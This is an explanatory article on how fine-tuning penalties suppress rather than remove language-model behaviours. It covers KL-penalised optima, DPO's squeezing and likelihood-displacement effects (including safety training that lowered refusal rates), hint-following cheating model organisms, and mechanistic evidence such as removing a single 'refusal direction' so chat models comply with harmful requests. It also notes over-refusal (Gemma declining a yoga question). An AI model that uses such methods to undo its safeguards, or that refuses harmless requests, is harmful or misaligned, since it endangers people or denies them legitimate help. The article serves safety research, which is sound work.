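# Penalised Behaviours in Fine-Tuned Language Models: Suppression, Reversal and Return

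## What does it mean to penalise a language model's output?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, so that it answers questions and avoids certain outputs, such as insults, dangerous instructions or code that cheats a test. Penalising an output means training the model to make that output less probable. The penalty can be a low reward, a label that marks the output as the worse of two answers, or a loss (the number that training reduces) that rises with the output's probability.

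Penalising an output does not necessarily remove the model's ability to produce it. A model that no longer insults anyone may have lost that ability, or it may still have it and use it very rarely. The two cases look the same in ordinary use.

### Logits and probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

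P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

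To write a completion, the software repeatedly draws a token and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole completion is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a completion has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the model produces it about 36% of the time. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.1% and leaves the other nineteen unchanged, the probability of the whole completion drops below 0.04%. A penalty can therefore make a long output very rare while barely changing how the model would continue it once it had begun.

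### How training pushes an output down

Pre-training adjusts the network's weights so that each next token in the training text becomes more probable. Lambert (2025) describes this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as minimising the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the real text. Nobody marks anything as bad at this stage. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) notes that models are trained on negative examples only in the last stage of training. Until then, a continuation becomes less probable only because others become more probable.

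Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It too makes some outputs less likely by making others more likely. If a developer trains a model on refusals, the opening words of a refusal become more likely, which makes the opening words of a compliant answer less likely.

Reinforcement learning penalises more directly. In the recipe that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people pick the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score text. The language model then generates completions of its own. Training makes the high-scoring ones likelier and the low-scoring ones rarer. Pushed too far, this yields strange text that the reward model overrates, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a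 charge for drift:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the completion and r is the reward model's score. The model in training is π, and ρ is the reference model from which fine-tuning started. β sets how strongly π is penalised for moving away from ρ. The log ratio, averaged over the model's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so the term is called a "KL penalty". The term also favours penalised outputs once they become rarer than they were in the reference model, because the log ratio is then negative and the term becomes a bonus. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty still gives a bad output some probability if the starting model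 did.

When software can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies the two rewards separately and works out what the −1 does at each token of a wrong answer. It lowers the logit of the token that the model chose and raises the other logits in proportion to the probability those tokens already had, so the most likely alternatives gain the most probability.

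Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train straight on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻), with this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

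Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) describes it as adjusting the weights to maximise the loss on the target examples. Other methods interfere with the network's internal representations. The survey *SoK* (2025) distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to stop the model from expressing it. The second kind can act on the prompt, the network's hidden state or the output logits.

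### A confusing name

Some machine-learning papers call training on penalised samples "negative reinforcement", which will mislead readers who know the phrase from psychology, where reinforcement always makes a behaviour more likely. In its glossary for neurotoxicologists, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines positive reinforcement as using a desirable stimulus and negative reinforcement as removing or withholding an adverse one. For example, a car chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt, so the driver learns to fasten it sooner. Using a stimulus to make a behaviour less likely is punishment, so nearly everything that machine-learning researchers call negative reinforcement is punishment in the psychological sense.

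Zhu and colleagues call learning from the answers that earned −1 "negative sample reinforcement". *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) uses "negatively-reinforced text" for an example that appears in training only with the lowest possible reward. Roger used DPO to make a small model, Pythia-160M, give extremely low probability to 2,560 invented passwords when they followed a certain word. He then trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after a different word. The other 5% had appeared in training only as text to avoid, yet their likelihood after the new word rose to about 13% above chance at its peak.

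The effect is small and the set-up is contrived. It depended on freezing half of the network during the penalty phase, and it appeared in only some of the models that Roger tried. But the logic is sound, because the weights have to encode which particular string to make less likely.

### Can and does, suppressed and removed

Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish capabilities from propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The system can produce optimal allocations when those factors are absent, but its bias makes them worse when the factors are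 present. In the paper's model, more capability only raises the chance of success, whereas a propensity can lower it by being too strong or too weak. "Capacity" here covers what a model can produce under some input, setting or light training, which is more than a single test of capability would detect.

Most penalties are meant to reduce a model's propensity for a behaviour without reducing its capacity for it. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant has to recognise common bugs to fix them.

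The mathematics results of Zhu and colleagues put numbers on the gap. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 63.2% of a set of test problems on a single try, but it solved 96.9% at least once in 256 tries. Training on nothing but penalties for wrong answers raised the single-try figure to 75.7% and left the 256-try figure at 96.9%. The model's habits changed a good deal, and the range of problems within its reach hardly moved. (These figures count right answers. They do not measure whether the model could still produce the penalised wrong ones.)

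A behaviour is suppressed when a model produces it less often but keeps the ability to produce it. It is removed when the model loses the ability itself, so that restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression is like a man who swears freely taking a job at a primary school and, within a month, no longer swearing at work. His propensity to swear has dropped, but his capacity is intact, because he still understands the words and may use a few of them on the drive home. If the swearing had been removed, he would have to relearn the words as slowly as a foreigner who had never heard them.

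A low rate of bad behaviour does not show which of the two has happened, and it may hide damage to the model. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. This one cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option. In the version based on the small model Qwen3-4B, the hint flipped 71.9% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. Gradient-ascent unlearning cut that to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with a hint correctly. He and colleagues therefore judge a method separately on how far the behaviour falls, whether it stays down under further training, and how much general ability survives.

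Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between suppression and removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls an ability concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none of these can. Two well-known unlearning methods count as erasure under this definition, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) is much stricter, reserving "true forgetting" for models that retain no trace of the removed data in either their outputs or their internal representations. It describes this as an open challenge and classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression.

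So the same unlearned model could count as erased in one paper and suppressed in the other. The amount of training needed to relearn the ability is a more useful measure than either paper's definition, because it does not depend on which prompts a tester tried or require proof that no trace of the ability survives in the network. However, it requires a comparison model that never had the ability, which can be expensive to obtain for a large model.

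### Four ways to invert the signal

If a penalty made an output less likely, reversing the penalty might make it more likely again. People use "inverting the signal" for at least four different operations, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Flipping the reward's sign turns r into −r, so reinforcement learning favours the outputs that previously scored worst. The KL penalty is a separate term, and its sign may or may not flip too. The model trains on text it generates itself, so if the penalised output has become too rare to appear in the samples, the flipped reward cannot strengthen it, at least at first.

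To reverse a penalty applied with DPO, a developer can keep the dataset and swap the labels, so that the rejected answer, y⁻, takes the place of the preferred answer, y⁺. The once-rejected text is already in the data, so every training step raises its probability relative to the other answer, whether or not the model would have written it.

Training on examples of the penalised behaviour is simpler still. It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the bad outputs as the target. He and colleagues use it as one of their durability tests, retraining each repaired model on the data that first taught it to misbehave. The behaviour's return proves little on its own, because the same examples could teach it to a model that had never shown it. A better measure is how much faster the behaviour returns than such a model would learn it. Narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, can also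 make a model misbehave broadly on unrelated prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

Shifting logits at generation involves no training. The operator adds a fixed number, a logit bias, to the score of a chosen token each time the model is about to pick one. In the three-token example above, adding 3 to the lowest logit lifts that token from 9% to about 67%. Because the weights don't change, any coherent text that follows must come from what the model could already do. The method is crude because it acts on tokens, and a behaviour such as flattery or cheating has no token of its own. Raising a score that training has pushed down also does not always make it usable again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a simple model trained to stop reporting one attribute of its input while still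 reporting others. In some cases the suppressed score still carries the information, but in others no change of bias can recover it.

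## What does a penalty do to the probability of an output?

During fine-tuning, the reward moves the model's output distribution away from the reference model's, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves. The distribution that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula. Training rarely reaches this optimum in practice, but the formula shows how much probability a penalised output keeps, and how much it regains when someone reverses the penalty on that output.

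### The best trade-off between reward and drift

Take a single prompt, x, and drop it from the notation of the previous section. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) are all positive, but they need not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, makes a proper probability distribution:

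π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) approximates the same optimum with a fixed logit bias.

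Suppose a customer-service model answers a certain complaint politely 70% of the time, curtly 25% of the time and with an insult 5% of the time. The developer gives insults a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and sets β to 0.25. The factor for insults is exp(−1/0.25) = e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Their weight drops from 0.05 to 0.0009 and the other weights don't change, so the total, Z, is 0.951. Dividing by Z gives 73.6% polite, 26.3% curt and 0.096% insulting, or about one insult per thousand replies.

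The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an output by a positive number, so no finite penalty can reduce that probability to zero if the reference model could produce the output. The same penalty lowers the probability more when β is smaller. The insults fall to about one in 420,000 at β = 0.1, but only to 1.9% at β = 1. An infinite penalty does reduce the probability to zero, and Cohen and colleagues use one in an experiment where they score wrong answers at minus infinity.

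Every insult gets the same reward, so at the optimum the penalty scales all their probabilities by the same factor. If one insult was ten times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. The model can still produce the same insults as before but very rarely does, which is pure suppression. The probabilities of the two acceptable kinds of reply also keep their old ratio of 2.8 to 1.

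### Undoing a penalty and overshooting it

Flipping the reward's sign, with the KL penalty left as it was, replaces exp(r/β) with exp(−r/β). If the reference model is the same in both cases, multiplying the two optima together makes the exponentials cancel:

π*(y) × π*flipped(y) = ρ(y)² / (Z × Z_flipped)

Up to a constant, the product of the two distributions is the square of the reference, so the original model is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. For example, the original odds of an insult are 1 to 19. The penalty divides these odds by e⁴, or about 54.6, which gives 1 to 1,037. The flipped reward multiplies them by the same factor, which gives almost 3 to 1.

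| Reward for insults | Reference model | Polite | Curt | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| −1 | Original | 73.6% | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| +1 | Original | 19.0% | 6.8% | 74.2% |
| +1 | Penalised | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The last two rows use the same flipped reward but give very different insult rates. When the penalised model is the reference, the flip multiplies the odds of an insult by exactly the factor the penalty divided them by. This undoes the penalty, and the model goes back to insulting one customer in twenty. When the original model is the reference, the flip raises the rate past its original level, to three customers in four.

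The 74% also doesn't depend on the earlier penalty. The ideal optimum is determined by the reference and the reward, so the weights that training starts from don't affect it. A model that nobody had ever penalised would reach the same optimum if a developer got the sign of the reward wrong at the start, as Ziegler and colleagues did by accident in 2019. So if a model produces many insults after its reward is flipped, that is not by itself evidence that a suppressed behaviour has returned.

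The second run exactly undoes the first only if it is equally strong. If a developer starts from the penalised model, keeps it as the reference, and halves β while flipping the sign, the output's probability rises to 74% because the push is twice as large. Two flipped runs in a row have the same effect if the second uses the first run's result as its reference.

### Where the lost probability goes

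Developers usually stop training well before the optimum. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue in *Suan* that the form of the gradient therefore matters more than the solution training would eventually reach. In their experiments, changing β in DPO did not predictably limit how far the model drifted from its reference. Zhu and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers often make the KL term tiny or omit it.

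What a single step does follows from the softmax function. Treat the logits as numbers that training can change freely, and take one step of size η that lowers the log probability of output y. The logits change as follows:

Δz_y = −η (1 − π_y)

Δz_v = +η π_v, for every other output v

In the customer-service example, a step of size 1 against insults lowers their logit by 0.95, raises the polite logit by 0.70 and raises the curt logit by 0.25. After softmax, insults fall from 5% to 1.1% and polite replies rise from 70% to 81%. Curt replies fall from 25% to 18%, even though they were unpenalised and their logit rose. After a third step of the same size, insults are at 0.03% and curt replies at 5%. At the ideal optimum, curt replies would rise to 26%.

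A little more algebra shows when this happens. For a small step, an unpenalised output v gains probability only if

π_v > Σ π_w² − π_y

The sum runs over all outputs, and it is large when the model concentrates its probability on a few of them. In the example the right-hand side is 0.555 − 0.05, or about 0.51, so polite replies gain and curt ones lose. If the developer penalised polite replies instead, it would be 0.555 − 0.70, which is negative, and both alternatives would gain. Penalising a rare output therefore sharpens the distribution around its favourite, while penalising a dominant output spreads the probability out. (It spreads to insults too, which is worth remembering for later.)

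Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this sharpening of the distribution the "squeezing effect". They proved for simple softmax classifiers that a training step penalising one label always raises the probability of whichever other label was most likely beforehand. The probabilities of most other labels tend to fall, and they fall further when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised label is already unlikely.

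### The squeezing effect in DPO

DPO is especially prone to this. Its preferred and rejected answers often come from people or another model, so the model being trained may have given both a very low probability from the start. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can keep falling while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster.

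Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many possible responses, including the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of each and random English sentences. None of these responses became more likely during DPO.

The missing probability had gone to the tokens the model rated most likely. Ren and Sutherland added up the log probabilities of the model's current top token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a faster rise than ordinary fine-tuning gave the preferred answer itself (−130 to −90). The top tokens do not necessarily make a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why heavily trained models sometimes produce repetitive text.

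Later experiments support the diagnosis. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports consistent trends in models from 410 million to 3 billion parameters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect again on Pythia-410M. The log probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9, which divides their probability by about 150,000. It fell by 26.4 for rejected answers, which DPO is meant to penalise, and by about as much (27.6) for unrelated responses. The log probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.9.

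The remedy that Ren and Sutherland proposed has held up less well. They first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the later penalty would apply to a likely output instead of a very unlikely one. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers above the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy, preferred answers fell by 12.2, slightly more than without it. Unrelated responses fell less, by 20.3 instead of 27.6. The remedy appears to reduce the squeeze without protecting the preferred answers, which developers care about most.

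Mouiche and Bahi got better results by shrinking the penalty on a rejected answer once that answer had become improbable. With this change, preferred answers rose by 1.2 to 1.3. Cal-DPO, an existing variant of DPO that calibrates the implied reward towards a fixed target, raised them by 1.0 without shrinking the penalty in this way.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeeze to training steps that push down rejected answers. These steps grow fastest in the directions where the loss has the most curvature. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of the damage comes from a few outlier tokens whose likelihood drops sharply, which can leave the whole answer with a near-zero probability.

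### When training on refusals made models comply

So far we have assumed that the logits can move independently. In a real network they cannot, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that, as a result, preferred answers can become less likely even while the preference loss is falling. They call this "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as the same word with a space in front, and catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

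In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with statements in a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times with different prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the two tokens were opposites, with "Yes" preferred to "No", the preferred token also became less likely, but the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

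This happens because of how a network computes logits. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and compares this with a similar list for each token, the token's unembedding. The better the two line up, the higher the token's logit. Training on a pair pushes the hidden state towards the unembedding of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common. For "No" and "Never", that includes their negative meaning, so the difference may have little to do with saying no, and it can line up with the unembedding of "Yes".

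For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score of how similarly the network represents the two answers in a pair. They add up the hidden states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with each group centred on a different score. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these losses, so a developer cannot reliably find the pairs that cause them by comparing the answers' wording.

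Safety training produces many such pairs. Razin and colleagues had two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write two answers to each unsafe request in a set. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and refusals always ranked above compliant answers. For over 70% of the prompts, however, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one and DPO penalised the other. Although the only goal of training was refusal, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

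Penalising one wording of a refusal was enough to bring back some of the compliant answers that earlier training had suppressed. This happened even though nobody had reversed a reward or shown the models more examples of compliance than of refusal.

The failure depended on the data. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose two answers the network represented most differently, refusal rates rose. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred refusals to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of other models prevented the drop too.

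Cherednichenko and Klypa found in 2026 that preferred answers still became much less likely under DPO and under SafeDPO, a version adapted for safety training. But in their tests on eight model families, both methods made models much more resistant to harmful requests. The models also produced lower-quality answers and tended to refuse harmless requests. Displacement is therefore still a regular side effect of DPO, but refusals do not usually collapse.

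### Training on wrong answers alone

A model trained using only penalties need not break down, although the points above suggest it would. The best-known evidence comes from the mathematics experiments of Zhu and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 7,500 problems, let it make eight attempts at each, and updated it only on the wrong ones. Its single-try score rose and its 256-try score held steady. Training only on the right attempts raised the single-try score almost as much, but lowered the 256-try score from 96.9% to 91.2%.

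Zhu and colleagues' method differs from DPO in which outputs it penalises: the wrong answers are the model's own, so many of their tokens were likely ones. Penalising a likely token spreads probability among its alternatives, as the inequality above shows, and they found that the model's outputs stayed almost as varied as before. Their update is also gentler, because an extra factor of π_y shrinks it as the token becomes rare, and because a model that has stopped making a mistake generates no more examples of it to penalise. The factor (1 − π_y) shrinks the update for tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar in a wrong answer, and so protects them.

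A second experiment bears more directly on hidden ability. Qwen3-4B has a plain mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained the plain mode with penalties alone, and it then solved 94.0% of the test problems on a single try, compared with 94.5% for the untrained thinking mode. Training the plain mode only with rewards for right answers brought no improvement. The network clearly had the ability already, and penalising what the model did instead was enough to bring it out.

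Later work has narrowed the result considerably. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that penalty-only training works where the model is already strong, but that rewarding right answers works better where it is weak, as on some logic tasks. We would expect this from the gradient, which moves probability to outputs the model already gives high probability, and in a weak model these are mostly wrong. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, and that penalties alone matched a standard method only when each model had 32 tries.

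*NGRPO* (2025) reports that training becomes less stable as the penalty grows relative to the reward. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), one of two runs with identical settings stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps. Penalising a whole answer also penalises its correct parts. *ResRL* (2026) tries to avoid this by penalising only the part of a wrong answer's internal representation that correct answers do not share.

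The most direct follow-up is *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026). They study tasks where a failure is certain but a success is not. For example, a program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. About a fifth of the passing programs were wrong in one of their programming benchmarks. They therefore penalise failures and never reward passes directly. They scale each penalty by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed, so a problem on which every attempt failed has no effect on training. Penalising those failures would probably just move probability from one wrong answer to another. Penalty-only training without this scaling did worse, both on the benchmark used for training and on others.

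With the scaling, Qwen3-4B solved 67.0% of the problems in that benchmark at least once in 512 tries, up from 51.1% before training. GRPO, a standard method that also rewards passes, ended at 48.5%. But GRPO did better on a single try, at 37.2%, while the penalty-only model reached 26.9%, slightly above its initial 25.0%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in 512 attempts. Zhu and colleagues had described penalties as refining what a model already knows. These views conflict less than they seem to, because failing 512 times does not show that a model cannot produce an answer. A model that gives the right answer with a probability of one in 10,000 will miss it in all 512 attempts about 95% of the time. If penalties made such rare answers a hundred times more common, the result on this test would look the same as a new ability.

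## Where in the network does the suppressed ability remain?

A low output probability can mean that a penalty has suppressed an ability or removed it, so researchers also compare the model's internals before and after the penalty.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The hidden state starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Each neuron i has a key, k_i, and a value, v_i, which are lists of numbers as long as the hidden state, x. The neuron adds this to the hidden state:

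g(k_i · x) v_i

The function g is close to zero unless the key aligns with the hidden state, so the key determines when the neuron is active. The value determines what the neuron adds when active. If the value aligns with the unembedding of a swear word, the neuron raises that word's logit whenever it is active.

### How GPT-2 came to swear less

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, a small, old model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, to tell toxic internet comments from harmless ones, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states, so they picked out the 128 neurons that add vectors pointing closest to that direction. One of these neurons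 promoted common swear words, and another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To check that the neurons helped to cause toxic text, Lee and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations, and scored the model's continuations with an automated tool. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted a single toxic neuron's value from the final hidden states.

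Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations then reduced the score to 0.208. After the opening "Holy", the model's most likely next word changed from a swear word to "cow", but the same swear word still ranked fourth.

Training hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Every set scored above 0.99, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons. But those neurons were much less active after training. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, so it no longer lined up with the toxic neurons' keys.

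Most of the neurons behind this shift were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron's output is slightly negative instead of exactly zero, so a change to its value still has a tiny effect, with the sign reversed. Together, thousands of these effects moved the hidden state but barely changed ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the change was spread across so many neurons in such small amounts.

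As a final test, they made seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model easier to activate. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as the original model's. They therefore concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

### The same test on larger models

This explanation is incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a team that included Lee, repeated the work on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this step alone should have reproduced most of it.

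| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the hidden state away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards that direction, so the fall in toxicity was the net result of many opposing changes. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts away from the toxic direction, toxicity fell about as far as it had under DPO, and further in two models.

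The main conclusion held after the correction. The neurons' values before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". They suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring the behaviour back, because no single part suppresses it. This spread across the network also makes toxicity hard to remove. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting RMU, a well-known unlearning method, to toxicity, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers.

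### Wrappers around an old ability

An earlier paper by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found a much more compact kind of change. They worked mainly with small networks trained on artificial strings of letters, so they knew which abilities each network had. One network had learned to count the a's in a string. They fine-tuned it to count b's instead, and in some runs every training string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A network can get these strings right by counting the a's as before and adding one, without learning to count b's.

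Jain and colleagues call the step that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that changes the output. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the network went back to counting a's and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned network's middle layers, although the network no longer reported it.

These results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The wrappers were clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of its pre-training value. At a tenth of the pre-training value, the probe recovered less of the old count in some runs. The researchers also built a network by hand so that they could inspect its workings directly. Its attention to the letter a changed only when they both used the larger learning rate and removed the shortcut from the training data. Fine-tuning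 can therefore alter an old ability, but in these experiments it usually did so only when the old ability did not help with the new task.

Lee and colleagues noticed that the wrappers from ordinary fine-tuning sat in a few neurons in late layers, whereas DPO's changes to GPT-2 were spread across the whole network. They conjecture that DPO's KL penalty explains this difference, because ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large local changes. The original ability survived in both cases, so a search for a single "off switch" could fail even when the ability is only suppressed.

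### Null spaces

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how such small changes can make a model refuse dangerous requests while it still answers similar harmless ones. They used another small network and an artificial language. Each request combined a task with an object, and whether it was safe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They compared three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, and a simple form of unlearning that raises the loss on unsafe answers.

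Their explanation uses null spaces. Part of each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, W. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Suppose that W turns the pair of numbers (p, q) into (p, 0). Every input of the form (0, q) is then in its null space. The second number in the output is always 0, so vectors of the form (0, r) make up the null space of the transposed matrix, which is W with its rows and columns swapped.

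Safety training adds a small change, ΔW, to the weights. For an input a, the layer's output becomes:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

Jain and colleagues measured ΔW in the last two layers of their network. On safe requests, ΔWa was close to zero. On unsafe requests, it was much larger and lay mostly in directions that W could not produce. Safety training had thus added a component to the layer's output on unsafe requests, which later layers could use to trigger a refusal. The original term, Wa, was still part of that output.

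The hidden states of safe and unsafe requests formed two clusters in the deeper layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers enlarged the weight change from supervised fine-tuning (ΔW), the network resisted attacks better and still handled safe requests as well as before. Unsafe requests that got past the safeguard had hidden states much like those of safe requests. ΔW barely affected these states, and the network carried out the requests as usual.

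The evidence for a clean separation between the old computation and the new component is weaker in real models than in the small network. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. However, they compared the pre-trained versions with the chat versions, which differ by all of Meta's fine-tuning and not just by safety training.

### A direction for refusal

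Jain and colleagues also found that safety training reshaped the cluster of unsafe requests so that a single direction accounted for most of its variation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported something similar in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal largely depended on one direction in the hidden states. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

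Removing this direction barely changed the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by a few points. Arditi and colleagues had not trained the models on any harmful answers, so the harmful answers that the models then gave must have come from abilities that safety training had left in place.

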